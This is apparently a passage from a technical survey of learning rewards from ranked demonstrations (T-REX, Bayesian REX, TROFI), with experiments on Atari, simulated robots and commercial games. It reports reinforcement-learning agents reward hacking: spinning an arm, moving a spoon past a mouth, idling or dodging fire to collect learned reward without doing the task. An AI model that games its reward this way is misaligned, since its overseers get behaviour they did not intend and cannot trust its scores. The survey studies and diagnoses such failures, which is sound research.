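This helps when bad moves end the game. Suppose an ordinary frame earns 0.5 after conversion, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per frame. An agent that stays alive indefinitely can expect a total discounted reward of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. An agent that makes a fatal move loses all of that, even if the rankings never showed that dying is bad.

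*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates this effect. An expert could stop the agent, which ended the episode. The researchers set the learned part of the reward to zero, so that stops carried no penalty. The agent still learned to avoid stops at the expense of everything else, and its success rate collapsed. To address this, the researchers still ended the episode at a stop but counted the value of the situation that would have followed.

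A method biased towards survival can look better than it is on most Atari games, because a longer game usually brings more points. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, tests for this bias with a small environment in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the game. Every step earns 1 in one version and −1 in the other, so a method biased towards long games does well in the first and badly in the second.

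The agents that Brown and colleagues rewarded only for surviving, in their check on D-REX, show how much survival alone could explain:

| Game | Best demonstration | Reward of 1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
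| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,123 |

Agents given a reward only for surviving, which contains no information about the game, beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games (Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert). Beating the demonstrator in those three is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything from the ranking. Enduro and Seaquest provide much stronger evidence, because a player can prolong those games by doing nothing, and the agents rewarded only for survival scored almost nothing in them.

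To discourage idling, however, the D-REX researchers added four 500-frame recordings of a player doing nothing for each Atari game and ranked them lowest. Without these, the learned reward function often gave agents a small reward for just staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it. The researchers acknowledged that ranking idling lowest builds in some knowledge of the game, since doing nothing might be the right choice in a very risky task. T-REX scored well above zero in Enduro and Seaquest without such recordings, so they can't fully explain D-REX's advantage.

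#### When the game goes on

The sigmoid can leave a penalty with little effect when a bad move doesn't end the game. In the fruit-and-egg example above, touching an egg lowers the converted reward by 0.38, less than the 0.50 the agent gets for surviving one more empty frame. Adding 6 to every prediction would fit the rankings equally well, but touching an egg would then lower the reward by only 0.016, and one extra frame would make up for about 64 eggs. The agent would still avoid an egg if nothing else were at stake, but it would touch dozens to prolong the game by one frame.

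Positive rewards cause a different problem when the player is supposed to finish. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal case in which each step the expert would take earns R and any other step earns nothing. Suppose an agent can either finish a level in T steps or alternate forever between one useful step and one step back. With a discount factor of γ, the returns are

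finishing = R(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

looping = R / (1 − γ²)

Looping yields a higher return than finishing a level in T steps if γᵀ > γ/(1 + γ). This holds for every level that takes up to 69 steps when γ is 0.99, and up to 693 when γ is 0.999. A sigmoid would favor looping even more, because the step back would also receive some reward.

Making every reward negative creates the opposite problem. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that the agent then tries to end the game early, which is bad in tasks where it has to survive.

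A better solution is to learn what the end of a game is worth. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) treats the time after the end as a separate state, marked by an extra input, and learns a reward for it. If that reward is r and γ is 0.99, ending the game adds 99r, which can be positive or negative depending on the demonstrations. Someone using T-REX could do something similar by padding the recordings with "game over" frames, so that some comparisons would pair a snippet of a finished game with one of a game still in progress. Nobody seems to have tested this.

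The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning methods, warns against games of variable length because someone has to hand-design the conditions that end them. Giving every game a fixed length removes the incentive to prolong it or cut it short, but that isn't always possible in a commercial game.

### Checking what the network learned

Brown and colleagues made attention maps to see which parts of the screen affected the reward. They covered a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with the game's background colour, measured how much the predicted reward changed, and repeated this across all four images in the stack. They did this for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted reward in each game, and concluded that the networks were learning relevant features.

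The maps for Beam Rider support this, since the network responded to enemy ships and to the shots that destroyed them or the player. In Q\*bert, it responded to the stairs, but the researchers could not find a pattern they could interpret. The highest-reward screen in Space Invaders is harder to judge, because the network responded to the protective barriers but not to the position of the player's ship.

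Ignoring the ship may be reasonable, because the game awards points for shooting aliens wherever the ship is. The response to the barriers is more worrying, since keeping them intact earns no points. But the method exaggerates their importance on this screen. All the aliens are gone, and covering empty background with the background colour changes nothing, so the map can't show that their absence raises the reward. On the lowest-reward screen, where all the aliens are present, the network responded to both the aliens and the barriers.

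In Breakout, the training signal affected which objects the network responded to. Michaud and colleagues trained their network to predict exact rewards, and it responded mostly to the ball, which shows when a point is about to be scored. T-REX's network was trained to rank games, and it responded mostly to the remaining bricks, with some response to the ball and paddle. The number of missing bricks is more useful than the ball for telling good games from bad ones, so T-REX's learned reward is closer to a measure of progress than to the game's own score changes.

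Such maps are easy to overinterpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used them to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using the maps as exploratory tools rather than as explanations. A reward that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, would avoid the problem, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can make the reward work less well.

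Michaud and colleagues use the maps to form a hypothesis and then test it on edited screens. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal square on a small grid. The learned reward was correctly 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. But a map suggested that the network's output depended only on whether a goal was visible, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. The researchers removed the goal from the grid, and the network predicted a reward of nearly 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, it predicted about 0 for an agent that had reached the first.

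The same kind of test would suit T-REX. A researcher could erase one barrier from a Space Invaders screen, then one alien, and compare the changes in predicted reward. In Enduro, they could change the odometer reading or the lighting without moving the cars.

However, a flaw in the learned reward doesn't always hurt the agent trained on it. On a grid with two goals, the network's predictions were badly wrong, but an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because the predictions were still slightly higher when the agent reached a goal. The flaw would matter if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

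## What happens when an agent optimises a reward that is slightly wrong?

An agent trained on a slightly wrong reward tends to end up in the situations that the reward overvalues most. A learned reward can therefore rank every recording correctly and still produce an agent that fails at the task.

### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a robot has to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, with the mouth at 0, the space in front of the face negative and the space behind it positive. In every recording, the spoon approaches from the front and never passes the mouth. Two rewards then fit the recordings equally well:

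true reward = −|x|

learned reward = x

The two rewards are identical when x is 0 or less, so each recording gets the same return from both. They also agree on any held-out recording in which the spoon stays in front of the face. But an agent that maximises the learned reward has no reason to stop at the mouth. With the spoon 30 cm past it, the learned reward is 30 and the true reward is −30.

Random errors also cause trouble. Suppose an agent can choose between 1,000 equally good ways of playing, and the predicted return of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The one with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 32 points on average. With a million ways of playing, it will be overrated by about 49. Ordinary recordings include few of the most overrated ways of playing, because the players weren't trying to maximise the learned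 reward. An agent in training is, so a more thorough search can make the result worse.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem on simulated robots. It uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has a low test error but leads to poor behaviour once an agent optimises it. In Reacher, one of the three main tasks, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

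The researchers trained an expert on the true reward and then, much as in D-REX, replaced between 0 and 100 percent of its actions with random ones. They ranked 324 of the resulting recordings by true return, which gave 52,326 pairs, and fitted a reward network with the same loss as T-REX. These conditions were much more favourable than T-REX's because the recordings included expert play, the labels contained no errors, and there were almost 800 times as many comparisons.

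Each pair of numbers in the table compares an agent trained on the learned reward (first) with a reference agent trained on the true reward (second).

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

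In all three tasks, the agent that behaved worse had the higher return under the learned reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore optimised the reward it was given, and the worse behaviour came from errors in that reward.

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. In the recordings, fast joint movement went with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The weight hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the agent could greatly increase its effect by spinning much faster than the arm did in the recordings. The held-out pairs couldn't reveal the error because they came from the same noisy expert. The feeding robot made the mistake from the spoon example, moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

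More comparisons helped in some tasks. Increasing them from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 6 to 60 percent. In Reacher, the same increase raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 93.9 to 96.6 percent, but the agent's true return fell from −13 to −43. One exception was HalfCheetah, where the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 comparisons or more. This was probably because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

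Tien and colleagues chose tasks that show the problem, so their results are little evidence of how common it is. T-REX's successes in Breakout and Space Invaders show that an agent can optimise a learned reward and still play well, even with far less data.

### Irrelevant features, noisy labels and hidden state

In Reacher, the true reward depends on the arm's distance from the target and the force it uses. The network also received joint angles and speeds, which are irrelevant. When the researchers removed these inputs a few at a time, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, a feature the reward needs. An Atari screen contains far more irrelevant detail than Reacher's inputs, and nobody can remove it all by hand.

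Noisy labels also did more harm than one would expect from the test accuracy. In one experiment, a simulated person labelled pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model, so most mistakes fell on pairs of similar quality. Fewer than 3 percent of the labels were wrong. Accuracy on held-out pairs was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the agents did far worse. One reward network with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced a worse agent than another with 98.5 percent.

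This is hard to reconcile with Yu's finding that errors near ties barely affect learning. The difference may be because Yu's method has no reward network and keeps comparing the agent's current attempts. An agent trained on a fixed reward can move away from everything the labels cover, where a small distortion in the reward may matter a great deal.

The clearest failure came from hiding information from the reward network. In Feeding, the agent succeeded 97 percent of the time when the reward network could observe the food, but only 4 percent when it couldn't, because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so only the reward network needed this information. The same may apply to a T-REX network that receives four images with parts of the display masked.

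Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising agents for leaving the situations that the recordings cover, but the agents did even worse. They trained a discriminator to distinguish the recorded behaviour from the agent's, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the learned reward. The researchers think the agents also exploited errors in the discriminator, because it stayed fixed during training.

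### Coincidences in a fixed set of recordings

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks in which something irrelevant usually accompanies success. They call the resulting error reward confusion. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Successful recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three tasks, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90 percent of the training levels but not in the test levels.

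Their remedy, IMPEC, builds a full ranking one recording at a time. It estimates how uncertain each weight in the reward network is, then picks the recording whose place in the ranking would reduce that uncertainty most. A person compares this recording with some of those already ranked until its place is clear, and the program infers the remaining comparisons. Sorting twelve recordings this way takes at most 33 comparisons instead of 66, even without using the network.

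IMPEC had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. In a task with lava to avoid, it averaged 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The standard deviation over five runs was 2.0 for IMPEC and 12.8 for the ordinary method, which learned the coincidence in some runs and the goal in others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is fairly weak. IMPEC made little difference in two of the harder tasks, and the simulated answers contained few errors. A wrong answer could put a recording in the wrong place, and the program would then derive several more wrong labels from it.

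T-REX already starts from a full ranking, so a method for choosing recordings would be a useful addition. A designer with hundreds of unranked recordings could use it to find the few in which features that usually occur together do not.

### Does the reward work for a new agent?

When a reward and an agent train together, the reward only has to be accurate for the agent's current behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such rewards still work after that training by freezing each finished reward and training new agents on it from scratch.

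In HalfCheetah, the researchers varied how long the first agent practised, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer practice improved the first agent but made the new agents worse. The researchers suggest that with long practice, most of the comparisons involved good runs, so the reward was unreliable for the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with. They didn't find this effect in a simple grid world.

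T-REX has the opposite gap, because its recordings cover weak play but not strong play. This suggests that low-ranked recordings, besides showing what to avoid, help make the reward reliable during a new agent's first attempts. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a finished reward by training a new agent on it. T-REX always does this, so its published scores already include that test.

In a grid world with two rooms, the first agents mostly stayed in the room where they earned reward, so the comparisons contained little information about the other room. A single reward network sometimes gave high rewards there by accident, and some of the new agents earned almost no true return. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first. Averaging five independent errors cuts their standard deviation by more than half. Averaging wouldn't have helped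 the feeding robot, however, if all five networks had learned the same mistake from the same recordings.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a similar test on nine Atari games. They froze the learned reward from their most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback. The predicted return kept rising while the game score collapsed. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets high learned reward through behaviour that doesn't earn true reward.

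Ibarz and colleagues also saw temporary reward hacking in some runs with continuing feedback, but the judge could mark down a new trick once it appeared often enough in the agent's play. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen, even though the frozen rewards had the advantage of thousands of comparisons from every stage of training. T-REX may be at risk of the same problem because its feedback is always frozen.

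Continuing feedback does not guarantee a good reward. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added ten of the agent's latest attempts to the comparisons and trained the reward and the agent further. The test error was very low, but true performance remained poor. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it is unclear why the result differs from the one on Atari.

Judges can also teach the wrong goal. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with Pong and Breakout, the judges prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive.

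### The price of staying in the loop

The nine hours of labelling for a full run have to be spread over the whole of training. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with people, annotators labelled new clips about every six hours, after every twelve rounds of training. A full run of 500 rounds therefore needed about 42 sessions over ten days, averaging 12 minutes each. Someone would have to repeat this for each new agent, or freeze the reward and accept the risk. With T-REX, a designer ranks the twelve recordings only once.

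A compromise that takes less work is to rank recordings in advance, train an agent, and add some of its play to the ranking only if it has gone wrong. This requires a way to detect the failure, preferably without a true score.

### Bayesian REX: many rewards instead of one

Bayesian REX draws many candidate rewards from the same ranking. If a policy scores well under some candidates and badly under others, the ranking doesn't contain enough information to judge it.

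A full neural network has too many weights for this to be practical, so the method fixes most of them first:

1. Train a network that turns each frame into 64 numbers, called features. The network learns from T-REX's ranking loss and from several tasks that need no ranking, such as predicting the player's action, estimating the time between two frames and reconstructing the screen.
2. Freeze this network. The reward for a frame is now a weighted sum of its features, r(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and w the list of weights. Only w remains uncertain.
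3. Add up the features over each recording. If Φ is this total, the recording's predicted return is w·Φ.
4. Start with random weights and change them slightly. Keep the change if the new weights fit the ranking better under the Bradley-Terry model. If they fit worse, keep it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. Repeat this many times and record the weights after each step.

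Because step 3 happens only once, testing a new set of weights takes very little arithmetic. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* reports drawing 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have to train an agent for each candidate, and training one took more than ten hours.

To judge a policy, the researchers let it play 100 games and averaged its feature totals. They then calculated its return under every candidate reward function and took the 5th percentile as a lower bound. If the bound is 20, the policy's return is at least 20 under 95 percent of the candidates.

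Agents trained on the average of the candidate rewards outscored T-REX in Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders, and scored somewhat lower in Enduro and Seaquest. Besides averaging, the features' extra training and the lack of a sigmoid on the rewards may also have contributed to these differences. The ranking was still essential in some games. In Enduro, agents scored about 475 with features learned from the ranking alone and 0 with features learned only from the other tasks.

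### A policy that did nothing

The lower bound can expose errors like the one in Beam Rider, where the candidates' average return was higher for an idle player than for a competent one. Suppose the candidates' rewards for an empty frame are spread evenly from −0.01 to 0.02. Over 100,000 idle frames, the return ranges from −1,000 to 2,000. The average is 500, but the 5th percentile is −850. For a player who lasts 1,000 frames, the same spread in rewards changes the return by at most 30 points.

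The bound worked well in Beam Rider but less well in two other games:

| Game and policy | True score | Average predicted return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest trained agent | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest, best partly trained agent | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
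| Seaquest, doing nothing | 0 | 2,472 | 843 |

In Breakout, an excellent agent looked far riskier under the bound than an idle one. The best recording had scored only 32 points, so the ranking contained no evidence about hitting the upper rows of bricks. A good policy can therefore get a low bound because it plays unlike the recordings, which is a drawback for a method meant to outperform them.

In Seaquest, the bound did not reveal the problem at all, because nearly all the candidate reward functions gave idling a high return. One reason may be that the method rejects any candidate that gives the worst recording a negative return, which favours rewards that are positive on ordinary frames.

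Ranking one or two extra recordings, the compromise described above, corrected the problem in both games. In Breakout, the researchers ranked one game by the excellent agent at the top and one idle game at the bottom. The agent's bound rose to 289 and the idle player's fell to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding one idle recording lowered the bound for idling from 843 to −578. These corrections depended on someone first thinking to test an idle player.

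The researchers also tested a hack that an agent had found by itself. In Beam Rider, an agent trained with an earlier version of the method had learned to move left and right between the enemies' lines of fire, which kept it alive without scoring. It scored 2 points in 2,000 steps and had a bound of 10.2. An agent trained on the game score had 2,135 points and a bound of 19.5, so the method ranked these two correctly. But the agent trained on Bayesian REX's learned reward had only 649 points and a bound of 38.1, so the learned reward overrated the agent trained on it, as in the robot experiments.

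Long games could also make the bound misleading for human players. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier and never fired had a bound of 39.0, while another who scored 315 points in a shorter game had a bound of 25.9. Comparing only the first 600 steps of each game gave the correct order.

### What the bounds can't detect

All the candidates use the same 64 features. If the network gives identical features to a safe frame and a dangerous one, every candidate rewards the two frames equally, and this agreement looks like certainty. For example, if a mask hides the air meter in Seaquest, no choice of weights can make the reward depend on how much air is left.

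*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* states that the safety of its bounds depends on good features, sampling that explores the possible weights properly, and an accurate ranking of the demonstrations. It leaves detecting a missing feature to future work. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) presented an earlier version of the method, which used features learned from the ranking alone. Its bounds were less useful for ranking policies in some games, and the researchers suspected that the features had overfitted to the ranking of the demonstrations.

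Separately trained networks don't share features, so their predictions could differ in more ways. With five T-REX networks, the lower bound for idling was below that of every partly trained agent in all five games. But this approach also underrated good play. In Beam Rider, the best partly trained agent had a smaller lower bound than the worst one.

### Checks before using a reward

Researchers use four main checks on a learned reward:

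| Check | Needs the true reward? | Needs a new agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | No | No |
| Correlation with true return | Yes | No |
| Distance from another reward function | Usually | No |
| Training a fresh agent | Yes, unless a person judges the play | Yes |

#### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Accuracy is the easiest check to run and one of the least informative, because it counts all pairs equally. If a reward ranks 100 recordings correctly except for putting the worst one first, it gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong. Its accuracy is 98 percent, but an agent trained on it will aim for the worst behaviour. The held-out pairs may also not include that behaviour, as in Reacher.

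Recent research on language models, where a reward model scores a language model's answers to prompts, has found a similar problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy can mislead when the test answers differ from those of the language model being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that higher accuracy on RewardBench2, a benchmark whose prompts differed from the training prompts, tended to go with worse language models after training. Accuracy on the training prompts was a better guide, especially when the measure accounted for how harmful each error was. For a game, the equivalent would be to have someone rank pairs of examples of the new agent's play and test the reward on those pairs.

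#### Correlation with true return

A plot of predicted against true return shows how well a reward extrapolates, but only for the kinds of play in the plot. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards without training an agent, by measuring how closely their ranking of trajectories matches the true one. It argues that this covers all the trajectories, not only those ranked highest, as long as the test set is large and diverse. That condition is hard to meet because the set would have to include tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

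#### Comparing reward functions directly

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance between two reward functions called EPIC. Some differences between rewards don't affect which policy is best. Doubling every reward is one example. Another is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each step. Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that gives each situation a number. The added amounts largely cancel over a game, so an agent can't gain by going back and forth. EPIC first removes the effect of shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test steps:

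distance = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal for reward B loses at most

16K × (size of reward A) × distance / (1 − γ)

when reward A is the true one. K measures how much more often the optimal policies for the two rewards take any particular step than the test set does. If the agent spends all its time spinning and only one in a thousand test steps shows spinning, K is at least 1,000 and the guarantee is nearly useless.

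Tien and colleagues showed how much the test set matters. In Feeding, they measured the distance from the true reward for one reward learned from noisy labels and one learned from perfect labels:

| Test steps taken from | Noisy labels | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| The agent's training | 0.164 | 0.130 |

On the recordings, the worse reward looked better. They found the same reversal when they compared a large reward network with a small one.

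EPIC has other weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that removing the shaping requires reward values for steps unlike any in the training data, where a learned reward is inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, so a small distance doesn't ensure a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this research to cases where few of the possible steps are available.

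The true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, so Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other. The largest group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. This works best when the rewards are learned from different data, because several T-REX networks fitted to the same twelve recordings could easily have the same errors.

#### Training a fresh agent

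Training a new agent takes the most compute of the four checks, and the Atari scores showed that both failures and successes can be misleading. But it is the only check that searches for behaviour the reward overvalues. Several runs are better than one, since different agents may find different errors.

Without a true score, someone has to watch the agent play. One warning sign is that the agent's predicted return is far above that of the best recording, but its play looks no better. The designer can then add that play to the ranking where it belongs, fit the reward again and train another agent.

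## Can game developers use rankings to shape how characters behave?

Game studios seem well placed to use ranked demonstrations because playtests and released games give them many recordings of play. Sestini and colleagues point out that these recordings mix players of very different skill and style, so a character that copies them may play badly. Studios also often want a style of play that no score measures. For example, they might want a guard in a stealth game to creep along the edges of buildings, or a cyborg warrior in another game to charge through the middle.

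In *Acting with Style*, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) argued that a character who behaves in ways that don't fit the game world breaks the player's illusion, which is one reason studios still tend to prefer hand-written rules to reinforcement learning. Often a designer decides how a character should move but would need an engineer to change its reward. The designer can, however, watch two recordings and say which looks more like a stealthy guard.

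### A character that hugs the walls

*Designer-centered reinforcement learning* (Microsoft Research, 2021) demonstrates the problem in a simple two-dimensional game. An agent has to get round two walls and reach a goal as quickly as possible, so it takes the shortest route and scrapes along the walls. The researchers wanted it to take a more central path, as a person might. A penalty for being near a wall was hard to tune, because one that was too large sent the agent on a wide detour.

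They used the method of Christiano and colleagues instead. They started with an agent that could already reach the goal and, acting as the designer, compared pairs of clips. A network learned the style from their choices, and they added its output to the original reward. Fifty comparisons were enough, probably because the network had to learn only the style. With T-REX, a single ranking would have to cover both the task and the style, so someone would have to decide whether to rank a graceful player who fails to reach the goal above a clumsy one who reaches it.

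Combining the two rewards was harder. When the style reward counted for too much, the agent went to the point farthest from the walls and ignored the goal. The researchers therefore subtracted the previous step's style reward at every step:

added reward = style now − style one step ago

The agent now earns style reward for moving away from a wall, but not for staying away. This is a form of the potential shaping described in the last section, so without discounting, a central route should earn no more than one along the wall. Yet the researchers found that their agents showed the style while keeping the task reward high. Discounting may explain this. If the formula is exactly as written, a fraction 1 − γ of the style reward remains for an agent with discount factor γ, or one hundredth when γ is 0.99. The subtraction may have worked mainly by greatly reducing the weight of the style reward.

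The researchers also replaced the weight on style with a setting that means something to a designer, the lowest acceptable task score. The program then adjusts the weight during training:

style weight = maximum × (current score − lowest acceptable) / (starting score − lowest acceptable)

If an agent starts at a score of 150 and the designer accepts scores as low as 110, it gets half the maximum weight when it scores 130. Agents moved farther from the walls as the researchers lowered this limit. With a limit of 150, they hardly moved away because they had no time to spare.

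The researchers judged the style by the average distance from the nearest wall, which an engineer could have written as a reward function, so the experiment doesn't show how well comparisons capture a style that nobody can measure. Aytemiz and colleagues also noted that each comparison provides only one bit of information and asked whether designers could use rankings to specify a style in more detail.

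### TROFI: ranking a few recordings out of many

Sestini and colleagues designed TROFI for a studio that has plenty of recordings but no reward. It has four steps:

1. Take a sample of the recordings and rank them from best to worst.
2. Fit a reward network to the ranking with the T-REX loss.
3. Use the network to give a reward to every step of every recording, including those outside the sample.
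4. Train an agent on the labelled recordings, without playing the game.

For the last step they used an algorithm called TD3+BC, which looks for the policy that maximises the average of

λ × Q(situation, agent's action) − (agent's action − recorded action)²

Q is an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow an action, and λ keeps the two terms in proportion. The first term favours actions that should lead to high reward. The second keeps the agent close to the recorded player's actions, where Q is more reliable.

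#### The 3D game

The game test is set in a procedurally generated city. In one task, the agent has to ride a lift to a roof, cross a bridge to another building and shoot through a wall to reveal the goal. The recordings contained 200,000 steps and came from an agent trained on a hand-designed reward, not from human players. A program ranked the recordings by score.

| Reward used for training | Score |
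|---|---|
| Learned from the ranking (TROFI) | 34.5 |
| True reward | 34.4 |
| None (plain copying) | 33.8 |
| The same reward for every step | 33.1 |
| Random rewards | 17.5 |

Sestini and colleagues concluded that human ranking can replace a complex engineered reward, but the table is weak evidence for this. A constant reward contains no information about the goal, yet it produced 96 percent of TROFI's score, so most of the agent's skill must have come from staying close to the recordings. Random rewards seriously hurt performance, so the learned reward was at least not bad. When the researchers imitated human mistakes by moving 20 percent of the recordings to the wrong places in the ranking, the score fell to 33.8, the same as for plain copying.

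#### The simulated robots

The robot experiments are a better test because copying does much worse there. The table averages the scores for three robots, on a scale where an expert gets about 100.

| Source of the recordings | Copying | Constant reward | True reward | TROFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained agent | 26 | 38 | 64 | 71 |
| The same agent's whole training | 21 | 27 | 62 | 61 |
| Half-trained agent and expert | 56 | 40 | 99 | 101 |
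| Expert | 91 | 40 | 106 | 106 |

The ranking helped most when the play was mediocre or mixed, which is the kind a studio is likely to have. The rankings came from scores, as they did in the game.

These figures slightly overstate TROFI's performance. The researchers ranked 5, 10, 50 or 100 percent of each set of recordings and reported the best result, but a studio without a score couldn't tell which percentage worked best. If the researchers had used the same percentage for every set, the average over all twelve would have been between 80 and 82, compared with 83 for the true reward. A designer might therefore need to rank only 5 percent of the recordings, if the ranking were as accurate as one computed from scores.

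TROFI failed on a harder set of tasks with a simulated robot hand. It averaged a score of 11 over twelve sets of recordings, while copying the recordings averaged 59. Training with the true reward averaged only 10, so the problem is probably the offline training rather than the ranking.

#### Why the learned reward sometimes won

With recordings from a half-trained Hopper agent, TROFI scored 80, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 59, probably because the learned reward made Q easier to estimate. An agent that trains by playing can try an overrated action and find out that it is bad, but an offline agent can't, so its errors in estimating Q persist.

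Sestini and colleagues compared the estimates with the discounted rewards that followed in the recordings. For the half-trained HalfCheetah, where TROFI performed better, the correlation was 0.56 using the learned reward and 0.14 using the true one. For the half-trained Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the true reward performed better and had the higher correlation, 0.53 against 0.45. They examined only four sets of recordings, but the explanation fits their other finding that rescaling the true reward improved its performance.

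Some newer methods train an agent on preferences without a reward network. Sestini and colleagues argue that a studio would still benefit from one, because a game in production can change every day, and the same network could train and evaluate a new agent after each change. That would work only if the network's rewards still made sense in the changed game, which the researchers didn't test.

### Steering an agent that learned from players

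In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict a player's controller input from the screen. They used 9,875 hours of recorded human play from Bleeding Edge, a commercial team combat game for the Xbox. At the start of a match, players cross a small island to one of three jump pads, which launch them towards different parts of the map. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose the same pad.

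The copying agent reached a pad in 56 percent of games. Further training on 300 successful recordings, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89 percent, but the agent still used all three pads. The researchers then recorded 1,000 of its games for training, and a program ranked them. It put games where the agent reached the chosen pad first, then those where it reached another pad, then those where it reached none. Within each group, shorter games ranked higher.

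The reward network reused the layers of the copying agent and gave one score to the whole game instead of a reward for each frame. With about 100 comparisons, which can come from ranking 15 games, it ordered more than 90 percent of new pairs of games correctly. A network that processed the screen with random, untrained weights did worse at every number of comparisons. The reused layers had apparently learned to recognise what matters on the screen when the agent was trained to copy players, whereas T-REX's network has to learn this from the ranking alone.

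After 9,600 more games, about a day of play, the agent consistently went to the left pad. With the right pad as the target, it succeeded only about 40 percent of the time. The agent almost never reached that pad from the starting points on the right-hand side, so the problem was a lack of successes to learn from rather than the reward. Only 1 percent of the earlier games that ended at the right pad had begun at those points. The researchers solved this by having the agent copy the 20 percent of games with the highest learned reward before continuing with reinforcement learning.

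This is good evidence that a small ranking can steer an agent that already plays like a person. It is weaker evidence that rankings can shape style, because the ranking came from a simple rule and anyone can check which pad the agent reached. Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that most games would need feedback from a real designer, which would contain errors.

### Aggressive and timid drivers

Researchers at Sony AI have come closest to learning a style from human rankings. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's judgements, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced. For every pair of recordings that the person compared, a program checks which one has the higher return under the reward function. Then

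TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

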